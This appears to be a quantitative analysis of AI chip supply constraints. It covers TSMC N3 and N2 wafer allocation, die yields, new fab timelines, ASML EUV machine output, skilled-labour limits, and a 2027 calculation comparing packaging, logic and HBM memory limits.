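The scenario starts from 437,000 N3 wafers for phones in 2026, which is about 24% of the N3 total estimated above. Moving 5% of them to accelerators would allow about 0.1 million more Rubin GPUs or 0.3 million more TPU v7s. Moving 25% would allow about 0.7 million Rubins or 1.5 million TPU v7s. SemiAnalysis doesn't state how many accelerators it expects from each wafer, but the 25% case implies a number:

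> 437,000 × 25% = 109,250 wafers
>
> 700,000 ÷ 109,250 = 6.4 Rubins per wafer
>
> 1,500,000 ÷ 109,250 = 13.7 TPU v7s per wafer

SemiAnalysis rounds its results, so the Rubin figure could be anywhere from 5.9 to 6.9 and the TPU figure from 13.3 to 14.2. The results for the 5% case are rounded too heavily to narrow these ranges.

Both numbers are low for the size of the dies. A Rubin package has two GPU dies of nearly reticle size. The table assumes 800 mm² per die and two such dies in the TPU v7 as well.

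| | Rubin | TPU v7 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators per wafer in the scenario | 6.4 | 13.7 |
| Accelerators per wafer with no losses | 32 | 32 |
| With 60% die yield and 90% packaging yield | 17 | 17 |
| Die yield needed to match the scenario | 22% | 48% |

A yield of 48% is believable for a large die on N3, and it falls within the 40% to 70% range that Epoch AI allowed for the B200. A yield of 22% is not believable, because the yield formula used earlier, with α = 3, gives that result only at 0.24 defects per cm², more than three times the 0.07 in the earlier examples. Nvidia can also sell some partly faulty dies, which should raise its usable yield.

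SemiAnalysis may be counting more than the GPU dies. A rack of Rubins also needs Vera processors, NVLink switches and other network chips, all made on N3. Nvidia couldn't build more complete racks with extra wafers for GPUs alone, so it would make sense to count each GPU's share of the other chips. At the yields implied by the TPU figure, each Rubin would account for as much silicon as 4.3 large dies, two of which are the GPU dies. Dean estimates that Rubin has 2.4 times the H100's silicon, which adds another 0.4 dies' worth within the package. The remaining 1.9 or so seems high for each GPU's share of the rest of the rack.

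Rubin's yield may also be lower than that of Google's TPU. The TPU was in production in 2025, while Rubin is newer and uses a different version of N3. With a 35% die yield, a 90% packaging yield and one extra die's worth of other silicon per GPU, a wafer supports 6.7 Rubins, which is within the range that rounding allows. This combination is more plausible than either explanation alone, though the public figures can't confirm it.

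Timing could lower both numbers. If SemiAnalysis counted only accelerators finished in 2026, wafers started late in the year would add nothing to the total. That would help explain why even the TPU figure is below 17, but not why Rubin's is less than half the TPU's.

A mistaken unit is less likely to explain the gap. Counting each die as a GPU would widen it, since a wafer gives about 35 packaged dies at the yields in the table. Assuming four GPU dies per package would give 8.6 packages per wafer, which is closer, but the scenario names Rubin, which has two.

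At 17 Rubins per wafer, the 25% case would add 1.9 million GPUs instead of 0.7 million. The number of accelerators per wafer also affects whether N3 was the limit in 2026. If half of AI's 1.10 million N3 wafers went to Rubin systems and half to chips like the TPU v7, they would support 3.5 million Rubins and 7.5 million TPUs at SemiAnalysis's rates. Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell, which uses N5, to ship in higher volumes than Rubin, so it would add at least another 3.5 million, for a total of at least 14.5 million accelerators. The memory supply estimated for 2026 would fill about 13.4 million packages of 288 GB after packaging losses, so logic and memory would be about equally scarce. At 17 accelerators per wafer, N3 alone would support 18.8 million, and memory would run out long before logic.

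The fast growth in SemiAnalysis's wafer demand is another reason to look closely at its rates. Its 1.10 million N3 wafers for AI, which exclude the N5 wafers for Blackwell, are nearly three times the 380,000 leading-edge wafers that Epoch AI counted for accelerators in 2025. In May, TSMC projected that demand for AI accelerator wafers would rise 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, an average of 82% a year, The Standard reported. Host processors and network chips, which Epoch AI leaves out, account for some of the difference between the two wafer counts. Lower yields in SemiAnalysis's model may account for more.

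Even in the 25% case, the gain is modest. The 0.7 million extra Rubins equal about 6% of the 11.3 million accelerators that Nvidia could package in 2026 with 60% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. They would need 200 million GB of HBM, nearly 5% of the year's supply, and about 44,000 packaging wafers. Chiam and colleagues acknowledge that extra logic is useful only with enough memory and packaging to match.

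SemiAnalysis's own forecast for phones implies a less extreme case. If phone makers had ordered for 3% growth and sales fell by 12%, they would need about 15% fewer wafers. The 64,000 wafers freed would be enough for 0.4 million Rubins or 0.9 million TPU v7s.

By autumn the slump had not appeared in TSMC's accounts. Its smartphone revenue rose 10% in the third quarter, to about $9.8 billion. That total includes newer, more expensive N2 chips, so it could have risen even if phone makers bought fewer N3 wafers. Wei did say in October that high component prices were hurting consumer markets.

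A change in allocation like the one Chen describes can also alter a forecast in units, even when AI's total share of N3 stays the same. At SemiAnalysis's rates, moving 50,000 wafers from Rubin to the TPU v7 would raise the number of accelerators by about 365,000 without any new capacity.

### TSMC's new N3 factories

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but it has made an exception for N3. In October Wei gave these dates for new production:

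| N3 factory | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, first new factory | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second new factory | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

TSMC announced the second Tainan factory in October, with a start date less than two years later. TechSoda puts construction alone at two to three years, so TSMC may have begun preparing the site before the announcement. The Arizona factory's start date is slightly earlier than planned. Construction there is complete, and TSMC is installing equipment.

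Most of these factories will contribute little before 2028. A line that starts in the third quarter of 2027 and takes months to fill adds few wafers to that year's total, which fits SemiAnalysis's two-year estimate.

TSMC is also converting N5 tools in Taiwan to make N3 wafers. This is faster than building a factory, but the added N3 capacity isn't all new supply for AI, because Blackwell uses N5. So far the conversions haven't visibly reduced N5 sales. N5's share of wafer revenue fell from 33% to 28% between the second and third quarters, but total revenue grew, so N5 revenue fell by only about 1%. TrendForce expects global 3 nm capacity to exceed 5 nm and 4 nm capacity by the end of 2026.

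TSMC's Arizona output was due to rise 1.8-fold in 2026, and the company describes yields there as comparable to those in Taiwan. In July TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei said the money would probably pay for four or more additional factories, including packaging plants, but gave no firm schedule. The new logic factories are for N2 and later processes, so they will not directly ease the N3 shortage. In October he said TSMC was also evaluating sites outside Arizona, including in Texas.

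### Capital spending and the pace of construction

TSMC planned to build nine phases of wafer and packaging factories in 2026. By October it had nearly 20 factories under construction. The usual number is four or five, according to 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. TSMC plans 13 more advanced factories in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad. These counts can't be converted into wafer capacity because they include packaging plants and factories differ in size.

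Spending has risen less smoothly. In October TSMC raised its revenue growth forecast but kept its capital budget at $60 billion to $64 billion (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). About 70% to 80% of the budget, or $42 billion to $51 billion, is for advanced processes.

TSMC had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September. To reach its budget, it has to spend $19 billion to $23 billion in the fourth quarter, more than the $15.7 billion it spent in the second, its highest quarterly spending so far this year. If it only matched the second quarter, the year's total would be about $56 billion. Missing the budget would be an early sign that equipment was arriving late.

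For 2027, analysts expect $75 billion on average, and the highest forecast that 张 cites is $90 billion. Most of this spending will produce wafers only in later years, so it is better evidence about 2029 than about the current shortage. TSMC's Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would grow or shrink, because customers kept raising their orders (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

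### Whether N2 ends the shortage

TrendForce regards the N3 shortage as temporary. It says AI chips moved from 4 nm to 3 nm before high-end phone and PC processors had left for 2 nm, so both groups needed N3 at once. The pressure should ease as the phone and PC chips leave and new factories open.

Chiam and colleagues accept the same mechanism but expect N3 supply to be even tighter in 2027. Their 86% share for AI already assumes that many phone chips will have moved to N2, partly because phone makers can't get enough N3, so a forecaster who starts from the 86% and adds the wafers freed by that move would count them twice.

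N2 has enough capacity to take the phone chips. The 437,000 phone wafers in 2026 average about 36,000 a month, compared with N2 capacity of 90,000 a month at the end of the year. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) gives a similar figure for N2. But TrendForce says companies fix most chip designs one to three years before production, so a phone maker can't move a finished N3 design to N2 when N3 wafers run short.

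In May, TSMC forecast that capacity for N2 and A16, the next process, would grow 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, or 2.9-fold in total. At that rate, 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 would become 153,000 a year later and 260,000 at the end of 2028. 정 reports 110,000 for mid-2027, slightly below the figure of about 117,000 that this growth rate implies.

In October Wei said that N2's yearly capacity would more than double in 2027. That requires few new lines, even though it is a larger increase than 70%, because N2 entered volume production only in the last quarter of 2025. If capacity rose steadily from almost nothing to 90,000 wafers a month during 2026, TSMC could make about 540,000 N2 wafers that year. Keeping the lines at 90,000 a month throughout 2027 would double that total.

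N2 and A16 output in 2028 would be about 1.6 million wafers if the 70% growth rate also refers to yearly totals, or about 2.5 million if it refers to year-end rates. A forecast for 2028 or later should allow for both.

Phones will share N2 with AI chips. AMD's MI400 already uses it for computing dies, and Chiam and colleagues expect AI chips in general to move there after N3. The competition for wafers could then recur on N2. The yield of accelerator-sized dies on N2 is also unknown. Wei described N2's yield as good in October but gave no number. In July he said that A14, the process due in 2028, had a yield close to 90% on a memory test circuit. Such circuits are far smaller than an accelerator die, so their yield can't be used as an estimate of an accelerator's.

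### Samsung and Intel

Chiam and colleagues expect the shortage to push some customers towards other foundries. Samsung has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain and won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, although Tesla is also having them made at TSMC. Intel has US government backing, which gives American companies a political reason to order from it. SemiAnalysis still considers TSMC clearly ahead in technology, and the free part of its article doesn't estimate how many wafers would move to other foundries.

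TrendForce is more doubtful about the next few years. It says that Samsung and Intel are behind TSMC at 3 nm, and that early design decisions have left TSMC as practically the only supplier for now. Wei told analysts in July that there was "no shortcut" to changing foundries, and that a customer needs about five years to learn a new technology, test it and bring it to full production. TSMC has an interest in saying so, but even if a customer needed only three years, a design started for Samsung or Intel in early 2026 would not reach full production until 2029.

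TSMC may also gain capacity from TeraFab, a Tesla and SpaceX chip factory project that began as an alternative to TSMC. Wei said in October that TSMC was discussing whether it could use that capacity. The talks had not produced an agreement, and he insisted that TSMC would have to run any factory involved.

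## Limits set by lithography machines and skilled workers

TSMC and the memory makers keep raising their plans, so a forecast built on those plans can be out of date within months. Two analyses look for limits that would apply whatever the chipmakers decide to build. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel starts with the machines that print the finest layers of a chip. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, 2025) starts with the supply of skilled workers.

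### From one gigawatt to 3.5 machines

The machines in Patel's estimate use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them in volume. For each EUV layer, the factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and the machine exposes every field once, which counts as one EUV pass. According to Patel, an N3 wafer has about 70 lithography layers, of which 20 need EUV. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines print the rest.

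Patel begins with a one-gigawatt data centre full of Nvidia's Rubin systems:

| Wafer type | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV passes per wafer | EUV passes per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| N5 | 6,000 | up to 20 | up to 0.1 million |
| DRAM | 170,000 | about 5 | about 0.8 million |
| Total | | | 2 million |

He gives the wafer counts, the 20 passes for N3 and the total. The other entries follow by subtraction, assuming an N5 wafer needs no more passes than an N3 wafer.

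A machine processes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so:

> 75 × 8,760 hours × 90% = 591,000 passes a year
>
> 2 million ÷ 591,000 = 3.4 machines

Patel rounds this to 3.5 lithography machines. At $300 million to $400 million each, they cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs about $50 billion, so money does not limit how many chipmakers buy.

Patel's figure of 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt is consistent with SemiAnalysis's scenario for phone wafers, which implied only 6.4 Rubins per wafer. At that rate, a gigawatt supports 352,000 Rubins at 2.8 kW each. That is reasonable for a GPU plus its share of processors, networking and cooling, since a B300 chip alone draws up to 1.4 kW. At the 17 Rubins per wafer that die size suggests, a gigawatt would have to support 935,000 Rubins at 1.1 kW each, which is too little. Patel's wafer count therefore very probably includes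 the other N3 chips in the rack, allows for low early yields, or both.

The DRAM figure of 170,000 wafers is also plausible, though it may be a little low. Filling 352,000 Rubins with 288 GB each takes 165,000 wafers, assuming a 90% packaging yield and the estimated 681 GB per wafer for HBM4. That leaves only about 5,000 wafers for the ordinary DRAM attached to the host processors.

### How many machines there will be

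Patel estimated that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. He expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade.

ASML (2026) has since published higher numbers. In July, it put its 2026 capacity at around 65 low-NA machines, the standard type of EUV machine. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028. That would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, or 104 in 2028 if both increases are relative to the 2026 level. The table starts from 275 machines, fills in the years missing from Patel's figures with a straight line, and holds ASML's output at 110 machines a year after 2028.

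| | Added, Patel | Year-end total, Patel | Added, ASML's guidance | Year-end total, ASML's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | 345 | 65 | 340 |
| 2027 | 80 | 425 | 85 | 425 |
| 2028 | 87 | 512 | 110 | 535 |
| 2029 | 93 | 605 | 110 | 645 |
| 2030 | 100 | 705 | 110 | 755 |

Patel's total of 700 machines, at 3.5 per gigawatt, gives 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year. ASML's guidance gives 216 gigawatts. If ASML kept raising output by 30% a year until 2030, the total would be 864 machines, enough for 247 gigawatts. ASML's decisions can change this limit only slowly because most of the machines that will be running in 2030 already exist or will arrive by 2028.

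The result also depends on when in 2030 the machines arrive. ASML builds each one in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and tests it again after reassembly. This takes many months, so a machine shipped in late 2030 prints nothing that year. Counting only machines delivered by the end of 2029 lowers Patel's result to 173 gigawatts, or 184 with ASML's guidance.

Patel expects ASML to grow slowly, partly for physical reasons. The light source fires a laser at droplets of molten tin, the stages that hold the wafer and the mask accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity, and each machine needs about 18 nearly perfect mirrors, made mainly by the German company Zeiss. Patel says more than ten thousand suppliers contribute parts.

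Patel's other reason was that ASML and its suppliers did not believe in the demand, so each company in the chain built a little less than its customers asked for. That reason has weakened quickly. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that by October ASML expected its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand and was looking for ways to expand further. Some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML had started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September. If its suppliers can keep up, ASML will pass 100 machines a year about two years before Patel expected.

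### Testing the 200 gigawatts

Patel said openly that he was simplifying. The next table changes his assumptions, keeping his 700 machines and his rounding.

| Case | Machines per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | 3.5 | 200 |
| AI gets half the machines | 3.5 | 100 |
| Throughput rises by a third | 2.6 | 267 |
| AI gets half and throughput rises by a third | 2.6 | 133 |
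| Logic wafers need 25 EUV passes instead of 20 | 4.0 | 176 |
| An N3 wafer supports 8 Rubins instead of 6.4 | 3.1 | 225 |

The share of EUV machines that serve AI makes the largest difference. Phones, PCs and ordinary servers also need EUV for their processors and memory. SemiAnalysis forecasts that AI will use about 2.09 million N3 wafers in 2027, enough for 38 gigawatts of Rubin. Making those wafers would occupy 133 machines, or 31% of the 425 in place at the end of that year. AI chips made on N5 would add to this. AI's share could plausibly rise from a third to a half by 2030 if AI demand holds, but a share of 100% would mean making no new phones or computers with advanced chips.

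Throughput is almost certain to improve. Patel says that ASML has more than doubled the capabilities of its machines since the early models, especially their speed and accuracy, and that the power of the light source is set to rise from 500 to 1,000 watts. ASML is also speeding up machines it has already sold. ASML (2026) said in April that it was meeting demand through new systems and upgrades, and in July it was still expanding its range of upgrades. If new machines became a third faster but the first 275 were not upgraded, the result would be about 242 gigawatts instead of 267.

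Recent production roughly checks the starting figure of 75 wafers an hour. In the last quarter of 2025, the world made leading-edge logic wafers at a rate of 4.3 million a year. Even if every wafer needed 20 passes, 147 machines working at 75 wafers an hour would have been enough, leaving 100 to 150 for memory and development work. Throughput therefore can't be far below 75, though it could well be higher.

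The number of EUV passes needed per gigawatt could rise or fall by 2030. Lithography's share of the cost of a logic wafer rose from 17% around 2014 to about 30%, and Patel expects its share of DRAM cost to pass 20%. Both trends suggest more passes per wafer. Better yields would reduce the passes per gigawatt, because each gigawatt would need fewer wafers. Less memory per accelerator would also reduce them. If Nvidia cut HBM from 288 to 192 GB per package, the DRAM passes would fall by about a third and the ceiling would rise to about 230 gigawatts.

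A larger change could come from 3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells vertically within a die, so each EUV pass produces many more bits. Patel thinks memory makers will very likely adopt it, but only at the end of the decade or early in the next. They would have to refit their factories first, so it probably won't affect output much in 2030.

The limit in gigawatts is also a poor measure of computing power, because chips that do twice as much work per watt would double the computing power of 200 gigawatts without needing more machines, provided they used the same number of wafers.

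### Could older factories help?

The podcast's host asked Patel why chipmakers couldn't go back to making accelerators in 7 nm factories, which can print logic with DUV machines alone. Nvidia's 7 nm A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the B100 performs a little over 1,000 trillion. Some of that threefold gain comes from better design, which Nvidia could reuse in a new 7 nm chip. If the world has about as much 7 nm capacity as 3 nm, as the host supposed, the old lines might add another 50 or 100 gigawatts.

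Patel agreed that this could happen if computing became valuable enough, but thought it unlikely on a large scale. He said that comparing arithmetic speeds understates the gap because large models run on many chips at once. The Chinese company DeepSeek has served its model from groups of 160 GPUs. Data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and about 0.1 terabytes a second between racks. Chips with smaller transistors can each do more of the computing, so less data has to cross the slower links between chips.

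Patel's example is less convincing than the principle. Blackwell can be about 20 times as fast as Hopper at running DeepSeek and Kimi models, although its arithmetic is only two or three times as fast. But Nvidia makes both generations on the N5 family, so the gain must come from design, networking and software. Patel accepts that some of these improvements would also work at 7 nm, but says that others would be impossible. Putting more dies in a package, as Huawei has done, also helps, but designers can do the same with 3 nm dies.

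Using the old lines wouldn't remove the need for EUV either. A 7 nm accelerator still needs HBM, and memory accounts for about 0.8 million of the 2 million EUV passes per gigawatt. If memory per gigawatt stayed the same, each gigawatt of 7 nm chips would take about 1.4 machines. The same number of machines would support more gigawatts, but each gigawatt would provide much less computing.

### The supply of skilled people

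Labour is part of ASML's problem. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on EUV optics, and their skills take so long to learn that Zeiss cannot simply hire more. Chip factories face a similar difficulty. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a workforce of highly qualified engineers and scientists, experienced technicians, and production staff. Formal education alone is often not the bottleneck for production staff, because many of the skills they need are specific to the job.

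Negele and colleagues find that shortages of skilled, experienced workers make it unlikely that AI chip manufacturing capacity alone will provide more than 10³⁶ FLOP of cumulative computing by 2034. This makes some scenarios in which AI transforms society in the near term less likely. They also think production could plausibly expand significantly from its current level.

The limit of 10³⁶ FLOP is extremely high compared with any forecast for 2030. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.2 × 10²² a year, so:

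> 10³⁶ ÷ (3.2 × 10²²) = about 32 trillion H100-years

If "cumulative" means all the computing that the world's chips could do up to the end of 2034, the stock of chips would have to grow about fivefold a year from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 to reach the limit of 10³⁶ FLOP. At that rate, it would pass 70 billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, more than a hundred times the 385 million and 550 million implied by Epoch AI's two projections. If the limit instead refers to what the 2034 stock could do in one year, the stock would still have to grow almost fivefold a year.

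The finding therefore rules out none of the production forecasts for 2030. The chip industry could still have too few workers, because capacity is unlikely to exceed 10³⁶ FLOP but could end up far below it. A shortage could slow construction in Arizona or at Zeiss years before the world approached that total.

Labour limits production mainly by limiting how fast an industry can grow. For illustration, if the number of experienced workers grew 15% a year and each produced 10% more chip area every year, total chip area would grow 26.5% a year. If chips also improved at Dean's rate of 1.35 times a year, and sales in 2026 were 32 million H100-equivalents, the stock would still reach about 630 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030. Even a fairly strict labour limit is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's projections, although growth that slow would eventually fall far behind the current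 trend.

Accelerator production can also grow without new workers, because TSMC can switch wafers from phone chips to accelerators. Labour therefore limits AI chips less than it limits chip production as a whole, until AI chips take up most of the leading-edge capacity.

AI might do some of the skilled work itself. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a LessWrong post, estimates that even artificial general intelligence, AI able to do intellectual work about as well as people, would raise annual growth in output of the most advanced chips only from 14% to between 16.8% and 18.2%. After four years, output would be 10% to 16% higher than without it. The post describes this estimate as a guess based on personal experience, which includes more than three years of work with AI in chip factories.

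### Ceilings and forecasts

A forecast estimates output from the most likely value of each input. Output can't exceed a ceiling, so each assumption behind one should err toward higher output. A ceiling that leaves out a bottleneck is still valid but higher than necessary, whereas the same omission makes a forecast less accurate.

By that standard, Patel's 200 gigawatts is only partly a ceiling. It assumes that every EUV machine goes to AI, as a ceiling should, but it also holds down throughput, yields and ASML's growth, and improvements in any of these could push output past 200 gigawatts. With 864 machines, throughput a third higher and 8 Rubins per wafer, the ceiling would be about 370 gigawatts. An estimate closer to a forecast of what EUV will allow could start with the 645 machines that ASML's guidance implies for the start of 2030, raise throughput by a third and give AI half the machines,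 for a total of about 120 gigawatts.

Chipmakers would also need cleanrooms to house the machines. At Patel's rates, 200 gigawatts of Rubin would take 11 million N3 wafers, about 4.5 times TSMC's estimated output in 2027. It would also take 2.8 million DRAM wafers a month, more than six times the memory makers' HBM capacity in late 2025. Patel expects a lack of finished cleanrooms to hold back production in 2026 and 2027, and EUV machines to become the main limit only in 2028 or 2029. If the memory makers expand no faster than their current plans suggest, EUV may not become the limit even then. Extending those plans to 2030 gave enough HBM for 26 to 35 million packages of 288 GB each, or roughly 74 to 99 gigawatts of Rubin.

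Even a loose ceiling can show that a forecast is too high. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) applies Epoch AI's growth range of 30% to 100% a year to current production and projects 7.4 to 144 million AI chips a year in 2030. At 2.8 kW each, the 200-gigawatt ceiling is about 70 million Rubins. The top of the projected range is about twice that, so it would fit under the ceiling only if the average chip needed half as much silicon, memory and power as a Rubin and EUV machines were used for nothing else.

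The same test helps explain why the AI Futures Project lowered its outlook for 2030 from 435 gigawatts of AI data centres to about 300. If capacity grows by the same percentage each year from 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 435 at the end of 2030, 180 gigawatts are added in the last year. That would take 630 EUV machines, or 90% of Patel's total. Growing to 300 gigawatts instead would add 111 gigawatts in the last year and take 55% of the machines.

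OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 gigawatts a year, which would use about a quarter of Patel's 700 machines. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google need similar amounts, and Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year in space by 2028 or 2029. Together these amounts come to about 256 gigawatts a year, more than Patel's machines could supply even if no one else bought chips.

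The largest AI models can grow faster than world chip production, because one company can buy a bigger share of the chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that a single company could own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. It describes the constraints on chip production as significant but unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030, provided that investment continues.

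## Why the models give different numbers

Much of the difference between the published results comes from what they count. Three forecasts from early 2026 about packaging in 2027 each use a different measure. Deep News' *JPMorgan Raises TPU Forecast Again on CoWoS Capacity Support* (2026) summarises a January report in which the bank projected shipments of 5 million TPUs. KGI's *Further upside for CoWoS capacity expansion* (2026), a broker's note from March, puts TSMC's capacity at 170,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026) reports investors' projection of 2 million "units", presumably wafers, for the whole year.

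| Source | Published | Horizon | Input modelled | Output unit | Headline result | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2024 projection | August 2024 | 2030 | packaging and memory, at one growth rate | H100-equivalents in stock | 385 million | forecast |
| Dean | April 2025 | 2027 | chip area | H100-equivalents in stock | 100 million | forecast |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 2025 | 2030 | growth in chip production | chips a year | 7.4–144 million | forecast |
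| *AI in 2030* | 2025 | 2030 | trend in installed capacity | H100-equivalents in stock | 550 million | forecast |
| Negele and colleagues | 2025 | 2034 | skilled workers | cumulative FLOP | 10³⁶ | ceiling |
| JPMorgan, in Deep News | January 2026 | 2027 | packaging | TPUs a year | 5 million | forecast |
| KGI | March 2026 | 2027 | packaging | wafers a month | 170,000 | forecast |
| Chiam and colleagues | March 2026 | 2027 | N3 wafers | AI's share of output | 86% | forecast |
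| Patel | March 2026 | 2030 | EUV machines | gigawatts a year | 200 | partly a ceiling |
| Investors, in TrendForce | April 2026 | 2027 | packaging | wafers a year | 2 million | forecast |
| Epoch AI's component model | 2026 | 2024–2025 | all three | share of 2025 supply used | logic 10%, CoWoS 87%, HBM 90% | record, estimated |

Three of the results for 2030 can be converted into H100-equivalents made in one year. A stock that grows 2.3-fold a year is converted by multiplying it by 57%, the share of its chips that are less than a year old.

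| Source | Conversion | H100-equivalents made in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2024 projection | 385 million × 57% | 220 million |
| *AI in 2030* | 550 million × 57% | 310 million, in the year to mid-2030 |
| Patel | 200 GW × 352,000 Rubins per GW × 6 | 420 million |

After the conversion, Patel's limit is almost twice the production that the 2024 projection implies, although it looks close to Epoch AI's 385 million beforehand. Chips better than Rubin would raise the limit further. The other results can't be converted this way. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counts chips of unspecified speed, Negele and colleagues' limit depends on how long each chip runs, and converting wafers or shares of wafers into accelerators requires choosing a chip mix.

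Dean expected factories to make 60 million H100-equivalents in 2027, while Epoch AI's 2024 projection gives about 21 million if unit production grows 60% a year. Both have output rising twelvefold from 2024, so the gap comes almost entirely from their starting points, which are 5 million for Dean and 1.75 million for Epoch AI. Based on later sales data, the true figure for 2024 was 5.3 million.

### A calculation for 2027

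Suppose that half of the accelerators made in 2027 are Rubins, 30% are chips like Google's TPU v7 and 20% are B300s.

| | Rubin | TPU v7 type | B300 | Average for the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators per N3 wafer | 6.4 | 13.7 | uses N5 | 10.0 |
| HBM per accelerator | 288 GB | 192 GB (assumed) | 288 GB | 259 GB |
| Finished accelerators per CoWoS wafer | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The N3 rates are the ones implied by SemiAnalysis's scenario for phone wafers. They already allow for failures and probably for the other N3 chips in a rack. The average counts the B300 as using no N3 wafers:

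> 1 ÷ (50% ÷ 6.4 + 30% ÷ 13.7) = 10.0

JPMorgan's forecast supports the packaging rate. For 2026, it projects 3.7 million TPUs and 248,000 wafers for Google's two design partners, Broadcom and MediaTek, which is 14.9 TPUs per wafer. A wafer that holds 16 B300-sized packages gives 15.2 usable packages at a packaging yield of 95%.

The mix also fits SemiAnalysis's figure for Nvidia's share in 2027, which the host of the interview with Patel cites as more than 70%. Rubins would take 78% of AI's N3 wafers, or 67% of all N3 output.

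The next table gives a range for each input.

| Supply in 2027 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers | 1.68 million | 2.0 million | 2.34 million |
| N3 wafers for AI | 1.77 million | 2.09 million | 2.30 million |
| HBM | 5.6 billion GB | 6.2 billion GB | 6.9 billion GB |

The low case for packaging uses KGI's figure of 170,000 wafers a month and assumes, as KGI expects, that most of the expansion will come in the second half of 2027. The middle case uses the investors' figure, and the high case assumes TSMC reaches 260,000 wafers a month by December.

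For logic, the middle case applies SemiAnalysis's 86% figure for AI's share to 2.43 million N3 wafers. In the low case, AI's share rises from 60% to only 73%, half the increase in the middle case. In the high case, TSMC runs its lines 10% above nameplate capacity.

The memory range starts from two figures for 2026. According to I-Connect007's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%*, TrendForce forecast shipments of more than 30 billion gigabits, or 3.75 billion GB. SemiAnalysis's figures imply demand of 4.3 billion GB. In August 2026 TrendForce projected that shipments would grow by 50% to 60% in 2027, much faster than the 25% assumed in the earlier memory and packaging comparison. The low case is therefore 3.75 billion GB growing by 50%, the middle case is 4.0 billion GB growing by 55%, and the high case is 4.3 billion GB growing by 60%.

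The four largest designers used about 90% of both packaging and HBM in 2025, so the calculation gives accelerators 90% of each. In the middle case:

> packaging: 2.0 million × 90% × 15 = 27.0 million
>
> logic: 2.43 million × 86% × 10.0 = 20.9 million
>
> memory: 6.2 billion GB × 90% ÷ 259 GB × 95% = 20.5 million

| Millions of accelerators | Packaging allows | Logic allows | Memory allows | Binding input |
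|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22.7 | 17.7 | 18.5 | logic |
| Middle | 27.0 | 20.9 | 20.5 | memory |
| High | 31.6 | 23.0 | 22.8 | memory |

Memory limits production in the middle case, but by only 2%, far less than the error in either number. SemiAnalysis calls logic the dominant bottleneck in one place and HBM the binding constraint in another, and these figures could support either claim.

Assuming a TPU v7 is about as fast as a B300, the average accelerator in the mix equals 4.25 H100s, so 20.5 million accelerators equal 87 million H100s. That is well above Dean's 60 million. If sales in H100-equivalents kept growing by a factor of 2 to 2.5 a year from their 2025 level, they would reach 57 to 89 million, so 87 million is near the top of that range.

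The packaging result looks too high. It leaves TSMC with room for 32% more accelerators than memory allows. Chiam and colleagues did describe CoWoS as "tight but easing" in March 2026, but in July TSMC was still calling it "extremely tight", as Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, reports. Larger packages could explain most of the surplus. For 2027 JPMorgan's forecast has 5 million TPUs and 405,000 wafers, only 12.3 per wafer. If that applied to every accelerator, packaging would allow 22.2 million, just 8% more than memory. (Some of Broadcom's wafers may carry chips other than TPUs, in which case the rate for TPUs is higher.)

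### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one assumption at a time, ranked by the effect on output.

| Change | Limit it sets, millions | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of accelerators carry 1,024 GB of HBM | memory, 12.0 | −42% |
| AI's share of N3 stays at 60% | logic, 14.6 | −29% |
| Every package is 5.5 reticles, 9 per wafer | packaging, 15.4 | −25% |
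| HBM die yield is 50% instead of 65% | memory, 15.7 | −23% |
| N3 die yield is 40% instead of 48% | logic, 17.4 | −15% |
| All new lines start three months late | memory, 18.3 | −10% |
| A quarter of accelerators carry 384 GB of HBM | memory, 18.7 | −8% |

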